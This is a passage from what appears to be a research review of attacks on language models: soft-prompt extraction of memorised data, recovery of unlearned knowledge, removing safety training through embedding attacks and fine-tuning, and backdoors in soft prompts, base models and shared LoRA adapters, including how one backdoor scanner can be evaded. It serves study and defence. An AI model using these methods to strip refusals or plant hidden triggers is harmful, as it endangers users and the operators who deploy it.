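Yang and colleagues also tested a defence, which edits the model's weights to make the first token of each memorised suffix less likely. The share of suffixes that CoSPED extracted in full fell from 63.9% to zero, and the share with the first five tokens correct fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%. But exact matching may make the defence look stronger than it is, because a suffix counts as a failure if only its first token is wrong. An attacker who guesses that token and adds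 it to the prefix might still extract the rest.

### What these rates say about current models

The four papers tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training data. Researchers need that data to check whether an output appears in it. Most leading commercial models in 2026 are closed, and their developers do not publish their training data, so the rates in the table cannot be assumed to apply to them.

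Other kinds of attack suggest that memorised text can still be extracted from somewhat newer models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model highly uncertain about its next token, after which the model sometimes outputs memorised text. The attacker does not need to know any of the training data. The paper reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 18.8% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and 10.6% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. These rates come from a different procedure than those above, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

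For a company that hosts a fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model, the more important question is whether a caller could train a soft prompt on the public version and use it to extract the company's private fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues list extraction from fine-tuned models as unexplored, so their extraction rates do not show how well this would work.

### Recovering deleted information

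Unlearning means editing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information. A developer might use it to remove private records, copyrighted books or dangerous knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. But the edit may only suppress the information, so the right input could bring it back.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested this on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The team wrote 55 short-answer questions. The original model answered 19 correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%).

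The team then added vectors after each question, trained to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening that did not give away the answer. The most successful version used the same vectors for every question, and the unlearned model answered 17 questions (30.9%) correctly. The attack worked nearly as well on questions not used in training. When the team trained the vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the rest, the model answered 28.6% correctly.

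The attack's success rate isn't directly comparable with the original model's 34.5%, which came from one attempt per question. For the attack, a question counted as answered if the correct answer appeared in any of several outputs, including some from the model's intermediate layers, which a remote user normally can't read. When the researchers used only the last layer, as a remote user would have to, the best rate was 25.5%.

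Repeated sampling without any trained vectors did slightly better than that. Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times, with settings that made its answers more varied, and got at least one correct answer to 27.8% of the questions. The full attack got correct answers to about two more of the 55 questions. Combining trained vectors with repeated sampling gave 38.2%, more than the original model scored in one attempt.

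This experiment gives good evidence that the unlearning was incomplete, since the model could produce many answers that it did not give when asked a single ordinary question. It gives much weaker evidence that an attacker needs a soft prompt to get them. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, which become more likely with every attempt. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether forcing an affirmative opening makes the model invent more answers.

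They also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. Its creators invented all the facts, so a model that predates the benchmark can't have learned them elsewhere. The team taught the facts to Llama-2-7B, applied two unlearning methods to 1% of them, and trained vectors to make the model begin its replies with "Sure, the answer is". The vectors raised the word overlap between the model's replies and the correct ones from 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods to between 0.49 and 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap doesn't show how many facts the attack recovered, because a reply can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong.

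### When the target contains the answer

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that embedding attacks are too powerful to show what a model has retained. Their attack trains vectors, which they call soft tokens, to force the complete correct answer to each question. They reasoned that if unlearning works, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens than a model that still holds the information.

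They tested this with TOFU on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using seven unlearning methods. If an attack failed within 3,000 training steps, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of soft tokens needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
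| Trained, then unlearned (range of seven averages) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

A model that had not been trained on facts about the fictional authors needed about as many soft tokens to output those facts as a model that had. With 10,000 training steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The Llama 2 result is more reliable because Llama 3 came out after TOFU was published and might have been trained on it.

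The researchers then replaced the answers with strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token made the model output 150 random characters, and ten made it output more than 400. This agrees with the storage capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured in single vectors.

### How far the objection reaches

Chen and colleagues show that a forced answer proves nothing if the attacker used it as the training target, because the vectors then supply it. This objection doesn't apply when the target leaves out the answer. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, trained on affirmative openings, and Ozdayi and colleagues trained on one set of suffixes and tested on another. However, web text contains many near-copies, such as software licences, so a random split can put almost the same passage in both the training and test sets, and the vectors could then carry the answer.

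Surveys have tended to miss this difference. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, accepts that soft token attacks cannot reliably audit unlearning because they can make a model output text it was never trained on. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still lists embedding attacks as a way to recover hidden knowledge. Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the attacker trained the vectors to produce.

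The statistics in Chen and colleagues' paper also support less than its title suggests. They found no significant difference between any two models (the smallest p-value was 0.509), but that does not prove the models are equal, especially when the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. The smallest p-value came from comparing 2.95 soft tokens for the trained Llama 2 with 3.40 for one of its unlearned versions. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 fewer soft tokens to 1.8 more for the unlearned version. An increase of 1.8 would be about 60%, so the data can't rule out a sizeable effect of unlearning.

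Their main point still holds despite this criticism because it does not depend on equality. The untrained model produced every TOFU answer, which shows that such an output isn't evidence of memorisation. The weaker statistics affect only the further claim that the number of soft tokens carries no useful signal.

An earlier experiment used a control that can separate what the model memorised from what the soft prompt adds. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave models some details of an email from the energy company Enron, such as its date and sender, and asked for another, such as the recipient. The Enron emails are part of the Pile. Prefix-tuning recovered up to 9.04% of the missing details from the GPT-Neo family, but at most 0.4% from the controls, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B. OPT's training data did not include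 the Enron emails, and LLaMA's documentation does not mention them.

Zhou and colleagues then trained soft prompts on false data, made by shuffling the details so that no combination matched a real email. These soft prompts still extracted up to 5.7% of the correct details from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, but no more than 0.1% from OPT and LLaMA. The correct combinations were absent from the soft prompts' training data, so the model must have supplied them. An attacker may therefore not need genuine records to train on, which makes the attack more practical. Repetition made extraction much easier, with the rate reaching 61.2% for combinations that appeared more than 200 times in the emails.

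### What a valid extraction claim must show

A claim that a soft prompt has extracted memorised or deleted text should meet four conditions:

- The attacker did not use the answer, or a near-copy of it, to train the vectors.
- The same attack largely fails on a comparable model that never saw the text.
- The attack beats ordinary prompting with the same number of attempts and the same rule for counting success.
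- Someone has checked the output against the real data, and the claim says how many outputs were wrong.

The table applies the first three conditions to the experiments above.

| Experiment | Answer kept out of training | Control model that never saw the text | Comparison without trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | Yes | Partial: GPT-2, without a soft prompt | Yes |
| Ethicist | Yes | No | Yes |
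| Dynamic soft prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| CoSPED | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes: OPT and probably LLaMA | Yes, with handwritten prompts |
| Schwinn and colleagues, Harry Potter | Yes | No | Yes: repeated sampling came close |
| Chen and colleagues | No, by design | Yes | Not relevant to their question |

The benchmark results still have some value despite the missing controls. GPT-2's low rates suggest that guessing explains few of the successes, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a soft prompt adds little when the model has not memorised the text. But researchers could easily run each new attack on a model not trained on the text, and doing so would strengthen the case for dynamic soft prompts in particular.

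The fourth condition is hard to meet in a real attack because nobody has the true suffix, as they would on a benchmark. Ethicist's confidence scores are one way to address this. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines another, which is to filter out false extractions using membership inference, a technique for deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Without such a filter, an attacker with a list of plausible phone numbers can't tell which belong to real people.

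### Auditing unlearning by other means

One way for an auditor to avoid Chen and colleagues' objection is to fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated text, which can't supply the deleted information, and check whether the information returns. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one unlearning method had removed. Those examples could not have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must have remained in its weights.

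*The Tokens Remember* (2026) uses a simpler input, ordinary text split into tokens in an unusual way. A tokenizer normally uses only one of the several possible ways to split a text. Unlearning and editing methods tend to change how the model responds to that usual split, so a different one can expose the old knowledge. The attack trains no vectors and does not need a copy of the model from before the edit.

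*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the deleted data remains in the model's internal representations. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this measure rose with the success rates of two attacks, one based on fine-tuning. A developer could use it as a warning sign before release, but an outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to compute it.

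## Undoing safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker can undo the training with a soft prompt or by fine-tuning. In a 2024 test on Llama-2-7B, the soft prompt worked slightly better than fine-tuning. In a larger comparison from 2026, fine-tuning did more damage, and none of the tested defences reliably stopped it.

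### How an embedding attack stops refusals

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with agreement to a request is likely to go on to answer it. In an embedding attack on refusals, the attacker chooses an affirmative opening and trains input vectors that make the model start its reply that way.

Schwinn and colleagues, who also used this method to recover deleted information, define two versions. Let Xᵢ be the embeddings of a harmful request, yᵢ the affirmative opening for that request, and P the matrix of trained vectors. An individual attack finds a separate P for each request by maximising

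log p(yᵢ | [Xᵢ; P])

A universal attack finds one P for N requests by maximising the average:

(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | [Xᵢ; P])

This is prompt tuning with a different goal. A universal P is more useful to an attacker because it can also work on requests outside its training set.

Refusal may be easy to switch off because it depends on a simple feature inside the model. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, build on earlier evidence that refusal in open chat models depends on a single direction in the space of internal vectors. In that earlier work, removing each vector's component along this direction stopped the models from refusing. Cakar and colleagues searched for text that suppresses the same direction. Suppressing it throughout the network worked better than suppressing it at one layer and one position, so refusal does not seem to be confined to a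 single layer and position.

### The comparison with fine-tuning on Llama 2

Schwinn and colleagues trained a universal attack on 130 harmful requests and tested it on the other 390 in the same dataset. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of them. Fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2-7B to remove its safety training succeeded on 88.8%, about 19 fewer requests.

The attack also matched the fine-tuned model's success rate in fewer training steps, 30 compared with 50, and used less memory. The paper gives the memory figure as 25%, which could mean that the attack used a quarter of the memory or saved a quarter. The team compared the attack with only one fine-tuning setup, which used different training data, so a better setup might have been as efficient.

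Individual attacks succeeded on every request for three of the four models tested, and on at least 99.4% of requests for the fourth. An attack counted as successful if any of several replies, collected while the vectors were still changing, contained no refusal. When only the first reply with the affirmative opening counted, the success rate on Llama 2 was as low as 68.5%.

The measure of success in all these tests is weak. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrases. This method would count a meaningless reply as a success and a harmful reply that included an apology as a failure. They also ran a toxicity classifier, which gave significantly higher scores under attack for three of the four models. Judging by their perplexity, the replies were at least as fluent as normal ones.

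Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the 93.6% measures only how often the attack prevented a refusal. The share of replies that would have helped someone cause harm could be much lower.

### Why words are harder to optimise than vectors

An attacker can use a gradient to adjust every number in a vector slightly in the direction that helps, but text can't be changed in small steps because a token can only be replaced by another token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different texts of 20 tokens. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest promising replacements but must then run the model on many candidates to see which ones work.

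Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that computing one GCG attack took 2,570 passes through the model with the settings they compared, while an embedding attack took 20.

An attack that trains vectors and then replaces each one with its nearest token usually fails, for the same reason that the nearest words reveal so little about a soft prompt. Cakar and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the "projection gap".

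Cakar and colleagues narrow the gap by representing each position as a mixture of tokens and gradually forcing the mixture towards a single token during training, so that little is lost in the final conversion to a single token. They report that this was 33 times faster than standard GCG and succeeded more often. Larger models resisted the attack, but the team had limited computing power, and a longer search might have done better.

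A service that accepts only text is safe from embedding attacks, but not from text that an attacker developed using them. Attack texts that GCG found on small open models have sometimes worked on large commercial ones.

If a server accepts embeddings, converting them to their nearest words may not reveal an attack. Schwinn and colleagues add new vectors to the request, but *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that alters the vectors of the words already there. If the changes are small enough, the nearest words stay the same and the operator would see only the original request. The operator can still check the model's replies, which remain ordinary text.

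### Training a model on embedding attacks

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to respond safely anyway. Word-level attacks make this very expensive, because training needs a fresh attack for each example. Xhonneux and colleagues used embedding attacks instead. For each harmful request X, their method first finds a small change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful reply ŷ more likely. It then updates the weights to minimise

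−log p(y | X + δ) + log p(ŷ | X + δ)

where y is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model from refusing everything. The team also developed a variant that does without the ordinary conversations.

One weight update took 3.2 seconds with the new method, compared with 1,568 seconds with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. Over the whole training run, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation.

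Training on embedding attacks often protected models against attacks made of words too. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the same kind of model trained on embedding attacks. Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, resisted every attack in the main tests when trained with the variant. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without the attacks did not improve its resistance, so the protection came from the attacks.

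These results are less certain than they look, because the team used only 40 harmful requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was computed from only four data points. On two other models, PAIR still succeeded often after the main version of the training.

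Some of the apparent safety also came from how the requests were phrased. Models trained this way tended to refuse commands and to accept the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. The R2D2 model even refused to tell a story when ordered to. The newer models made this mistake less often.

The method limits δ to small changes around real tokens, while the attack by Schwinn and colleagues adds new vectors of any size. The main tests also used only text attacks. The results support adversarial training as protection for a text service, but they are not evidence that it makes an embedding interface safe.

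### Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

Circuit breakers are a defence that acts on a model's internal vectors while it writes a harmful reply, whatever input led to that reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained them with two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. Let h be the original model's internal vector for a piece of text and h′ the defended model's vector for the same text. On harmful text, training minimises

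max(0, cos(h, h′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. At zero, the new vector is at right angles to the old one, and the model should no longer be able to continue the harmful reply. On ordinary text, training minimises the distance between h and h′, so that normal behaviour stays the same. The team trained these changes as LoRA adapters.

The defence barely affected the models' scores on ordinary tasks and greatly reduced the success of many attacks, including embedding attacks. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, tested the same two models with a better embedding attack. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

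| Model and attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No circuit breakers, original attack | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Circuit breakers, original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers, improved training of the vectors | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Circuit breakers, improved training and 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The third row is the most informative because the attack succeeded more than half the time while still having only one attempt per request, which shows that the original test had used a poor attack. In the last row, the attacker had 20 attempts per request, which would raise the success rate even without a better attack. Zou and colleagues found that the defended models complied with 4.9% and 1.2% of harmful requests without an attack. At those rates, 20 independent attempts would succeed on at most about 63% and 21% of requests, so repetition alone does not explain the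 result.

Unlike the earlier test on Llama 2, this one used a language model trained to classify replies as harmful or harmless. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies it had classified as harmful, of which one was harmless, and 20 it had classified as harmless, of which three were harmful. The classifier therefore seems to have missed more harmful replies than it wrongly flagged harmless ones, although the samples are small.

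Both teams call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing closed models, whose users cannot send vectors. Schwinn and Geisler consider them useful for checking new defences, because an attacker with unlimited control over the input vectors should nearly always succeed. A defence that appears to stop such an attacker was probably tested with a weak attack. Their result does not show how well circuit breakers protect a service that accepts only text, but they mention early reports that people had got past the defence with handwritten prompts.

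### Tests on newer open-weight models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, against nine ways of weakening their safety training. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. This is stricter than searching for refusal phrases, though a convincing answer can still be wrong.

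For each fine-tuning attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest harmfulness score, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The limit matters because a model damaged by fine-tuning can look dangerous when it is only incompetent. Without the limit, the highest-scoring version of Qwen3-8B was one whose accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

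For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 across the models, and LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.81. An attack that adds a jailbreak prompt to the training examples scored highest, at 0.84. Larger models were no safer. With only 64 harmful examples, LoRA fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93.

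The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, which seems to contradict Schwinn and colleagues. The results probably differ because Schwinn and colleagues trained one set of vectors for many requests, whereas *TamperBench* follows Schwinn and Geisler in attacking each request separately. Fine-tuning only has to be done once for any number of requests.

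The ranking is also unfair to the embedding attack. Because that attack takes a lot of compute, Hossain and colleagues ran it with only one group of settings, from 2024, while for each fine-tuning attack they tried 40 groups and used the best. The results therefore support fine-tuning as the more practical choice for someone who has the weights, but they don't show how strong an embedding attack could be on these models.

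Most defences failed. After malicious fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers refused about as rarely as one without them. So did a model with latent adversarial training, which resembles Xhonneux and colleagues' method but alters internal vectors instead of input embeddings. These failures are little evidence of how the defences handle text attacks, since fine-tuning can overwrite what a defence taught the model. TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%.

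Defences built against fine-tuning can also leave models open to easier attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Hossain et al., 2026) reports that models with these defences still gave harmful answers when an attacker removed the refusal direction from the weights or wrote the beginning of the model's reply. Neither attack requires training. The paper concludes that the defences suppress harmful knowledge without deleting it, and proposes including refusal-direction removal in safety training. Hossain and colleagues did not test the alternative of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

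### When the provider does the training

A customer of a fine-tuning service can weaken a closed model's safety training through the examples they upload. Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's main models at the time.

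Fine-tuning can still weaken safety training unintentionally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that this could happen to chat models even when the training examples were entirely harmless. Unlike a backdoor, the weakening needs no trigger and can affect the response to any harmful request. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

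Hossain and colleagues measured a similar effect by training models on passages from books. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after this training, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. Ordinary customers would probably see less damage, because the researchers again chose the most harmful result from 40 settings and because book passages are unusual training data for a chat model.

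A provider can respond by screening the uploaded examples, mixing safety examples into the training, limiting the amount of training, and testing or repairing the result before the customer can use it. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do any of these things once someone has downloaded the weights.

Screening the data is the most obvious of these measures, and providers of closed models do moderate uploads. But attackers can write examples that pass moderation and still teach a model harmful behaviour, as Hossain and colleagues note. Screening also cannot catch the unintended cases, because their data contains nothing harmful. A provider therefore needs to test the tuned model as well, for instance by comparing how often it refuses the same harmful requests before and after training.

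Defences built into the base model also seem to work better when the provider limits what an attacker can do. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence that prepares a model in advance so that a step of harmful training achieves as little as possible. Against a weaker attack, a short training run with only 2% harmful data, Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the Llama 3 base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. It made almost no difference against the full attack. The team had tuned Booster against the weaker attack, so it might do worse against an attack it was not tuned for.

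Li and colleagues found the same weakness more generally. A defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another, and how well it worked depended on the model. A provider should therefore combine several defences and test them on each model it offers.

Outsiders have little evidence about how well commercial services do this. Zhou and colleagues' review of hosted models found that researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they had tested attacks. Most of the figures above come from open models on researchers' own machines, where no provider screened the data or checked the result. They show what fine-tuning can do to a model, but not how often a customer could get the same result from a commercial service in 2026.

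## Backdoors in soft prompts and adapters supplied by others

A soft prompt or adapter made by a stranger can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The backdoor can harm both the operator who installs the file and the people who use the model. In laboratory tests, backdoored soft prompts produced the attacker's chosen answer for about 90% or more of the inputs that contained the trigger, and remained accurate on other inputs. LoRA adapters are the greater concern in practice because people share them far more often.

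### Training a backdoor

An attacker who trains a backdoor pursues two goals at once. The training data contains clean examples with correct labels, and poisoned examples in which the attacker has inserted the trigger and changed the label. Let P be the trained vectors or adapter weights, τ the trigger and y* the answer that the attacker wants. Training minimises

Σ loss(x, y; P) + Σ loss(x with τ, y*; P)

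where the first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. The first sum keeps the file useful, and the second makes the trigger work.

Researchers report one number for each goal. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's answer. A high success rate means little without good clean accuracy, because nobody would keep using a file that performs badly on ordinary inputs. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied four older attacks to soft prompts trained on very few examples. The two attacks with the highest success rates left the model with a clean accuracy of about 50% on tasks with two possible answers, which is no better than chance.

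The attacker can poison the finished file, the model underneath it or the data used to train it:

| What the attacker poisons | What the victim does | What carries the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| A soft prompt or adapter | Installs it on a clean base model | The installed file |
| The base model | Trains a soft prompt on it with clean data | The base model, and so every system built on it |
| The tuning data | Trains a soft prompt or adapter on it | The victim's own soft prompt or adapter |

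Deleting the soft prompt or adapter removes the backdoor unless the base model carries it.

### Poisoned soft prompts

The attacker in Cai and colleagues' study is a company that trains soft prompts for customers. A customer uploads a small set of examples, and the company returns a model that works well but contains a backdoor. The researchers tested this attack on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters. They used two methods of training soft prompts, DART and P-tuning, with 16 training examples per label.

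| Task | Clean accuracy, DART | Attack success, DART | Clean accuracy, P-tuning | Attack success, P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2 dataset) | 92.0% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Film reviews (MR dataset) | 87.2% | 97.1% | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| Customer reviews | 90.6% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 95.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.3% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 97.5% |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 85.5% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 90.4% |

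These results are weaker evidence about soft prompts than the paper's title suggests, because Cai and colleagues list the base model's weights among the parameters the attacker trains. The customer therefore receives an altered model as well as a soft prompt, so the table doesn't show what a poisoned soft prompt can do to a frozen model.

The choice of triggers may also have raised the success rates. The attack searches for words that a clean model already associates with the attacker's label, and picks the most effective ones for each input. Adding strongly positive words to a negative film review could mislead even a model with no backdoor. Testing the same words on a clean model would show how much of the success comes from the backdoor.

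Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) kept the base model frozen in *POISONPROMPT*. In their scenario, an attacker sells or licenses a finished prompt to a company that runs a language model. They tested the attack on two BERT-type models and LLaMA-7B, using six classification datasets and soft prompts of 10 to 32 vectors, and poisoned 5% of the training examples. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than 10%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded 100% of the time with both kinds of soft prompt, compared with 93.2% for a prompt made of ordinary words.

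Training adjusts the trigger along with the soft prompt, so it selects trigger words that push the model towards the attacker's answer. The doubt about Cai and colleagues' triggers applies here too.

Both studies tested small models on classification, where the attacker only has to change the output label. A backdoor in a chatbot or coding assistant would usually have to produce longer text that fits the request.

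Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) point out in *LMSanitator* that users have little reason to install a stranger's soft prompt, because prompt tuning is meant to take few enough resources for them to do it themselves. Since then, IBM and the makers of vLLM have dropped support for stored soft prompts, which makes the attack even less likely. An operator who does accept a stranger's soft prompt can't rely on reading the words nearest to its vectors to check it, because those words reveal so little.

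### Poisoned tuning data

An attacker who can't supply the finished file may still be able to slip examples into the victim's training data. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared how this affects soft prompts, LoRA adapters and in-context examples (worked examples placed in the prompt as ordinary text) in *Last One Standing*. They inserted an unusual word at the start of some training sentences, relabeled those sentences as the attacker chose, and added them to the clean data.

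For soft prompts and LoRA, the poisoning rate ranged from 10% to 75%. The attack succeeded more often as the rate rose, while accuracy on clean inputs fell slightly. For in-context learning, one, two or three of the four examples were poisoned. The attack's success rate stayed close to random guessing however many were poisoned, on all three models tested, the largest of which was LLaMA-7B. Whether the poisoned example came first or last made little difference.

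Random guessing is the right baseline because Wen and colleagues counted every test sentence, including those that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. On a dataset with four equally common classes, an accurate model without a backdoor would therefore assign about 25% of the sentences to that class. The in-context examples seem to have created almost no backdoor effect.

The comparison is uneven because the same poisoning rate means a different number of poisoned examples for each method. Wen and colleagues trained the LoRA adapters on 200 to 300 clean examples for these tasks and the soft prompts on 200 to 900. A rate of 25% means dozens of poisoned examples for LoRA but only one for in-context learning. They suspect that in-context learning resisted the attack because it uses so few examples. The result might differ for a longer prompt with many poisoned examples.

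The poisoning rates are also high for a real attack. A victim who reads a few dozen training examples would probably notice that one in ten starts with the same strange word. The experiment was designed to compare the three methods and doesn't show the lowest poisoning rate that would work.

In-context learning offers no protection if the base model is already poisoned. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a backdoor planted by fine-tuning still worked when all the examples in the prompt were clean.

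### A poisoned base model

A backdoored base model can corrupt every soft prompt that its users later train on it, even if their data is clean. The attacker doesn't know what tasks those users will choose, so the backdoor can't aim at a particular label. The attacker instead trains the model so that a trigger t always leads to the same internal output vector v, whatever the rest of the text says:

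f(x) ≈ f₀(x) and f(x with t) ≈ v

where f₀ is the original model and f the poisoned one. When a user builds a classifier on this model, every input with the trigger looks the same to the classifier and gets the same label. The attacker can't predict which label that will be, and so plants several triggers with very different vectors. Once the system is running, the attacker queries it to find a trigger that gives the desired result, such as getting a spam email past a filter.

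Wei and colleagues poisoned a copy of RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes on a consumer graphics card. They then trained soft prompts on poisoned models for six classification tasks. In 39 of 72 experiments, the triggers changed the model's answer more than 99% of the time.

Wei and colleagues found that this kind of backdoor persisted under prompt tuning, which freezes the base model, but gradually faded under full fine-tuning as the amount of clean training data grew.

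They also report that soft prompts at the input were more vulnerable than trained vectors at every layer. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time in 20 of 24 experiments with soft prompts at the input and in 19 of 48 with vectors at every layer. But they used one attack on the soft prompts and two others on the vectors at every layer, so the difference could come from the attacks.

### Scanning a base model with a soft prompt

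LMSanitator, the scanner that Wei and colleagues built, searches for the attacker's output vectors instead of the trigger words. It inserts trainable vectors into clean sentences and adjusts the vectors to move the model's output as far as possible from normal, while making the outputs for different sentences as similar as possible. A trigger has both effects in a poisoned model, so the scanner reports a backdoor if it finds vectors that do the same. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of ordinary sentences (2,000 in the experiments), but doesn't need to know the trigger.

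The researchers tested the scanner on 960 models, half of them clean, and it classified 92.8% correctly. The table shows the errors for each type of base model.

| Base model | Clean models flagged | Poisoned models missed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 8 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| BERT-base | 0 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| All | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 40 of 480 (8.3%) |

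The scanner missed more backdoors in the larger version of each model, because its search finds a solution less often there. It may therefore miss even more in current models, which are many times larger than RoBERTa-large.

A false-alarm rate of 6% would also be a problem for a public hub. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would probably find it, but would also flag about 60 clean models, and someone would have to investigate all of them. A company that wants to check one model before using it could accept the same error rate much more easily.

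LMSanitator can also monitor a running model and remove suspected trigger words from its input. This cut the attack success rate to below 1% in 40 of the 72 experiments. That result assumes a perfect scan, because the researchers gave the monitor any attacker vectors the scan had missed.

An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it, but has to give up much of the control over the model's output. Wei and colleagues trained poisoned RoBERTa-base models with an added penalty that kept the outputs for different sentences apart. In one of the two attacks they adapted this way, a strong penalty cut detection from 100% to 3%. The share of inputs that the trigger pushed to a wrong label also fell, from 100% to 41%, and the share given the attacker's intended label fell to 18%. With a weaker penalty, those shares were 78% and 38%, but the scanner still caught half of the models. With an even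 stronger penalty, the scanner caught none, but the shares fell to 21% and 10%.

The scanner is no help against a poisoned soft prompt on a clean base model, because the weights it examines contain no backdoor.

### Adapters from public hubs

Users have a better reason to trust a stranger's adapter than a stranger's soft prompt or whole model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that few people would download an unknown person's language model when established companies offer good ones for free. An adapter for a special task takes almost no effort to try and may offer something that the big companies don't. In May 2025, Hugging Face hosted 4,543 adapters for the four popular models in the study, and 4,311 of them (95%) were LoRA adapters.

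Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who trains one adapter that contains only a backdoor, merges it with useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads the results. Merging requires no further training, so the attacker can reuse the same backdoor many times. An earlier attack, TrojanPlugin, aimed to make a model with access to tools download malicious files, but it needed the training data for each task or some knowledge of it. Liu and colleagues see avoiding this requirement as the main advantage of their method.

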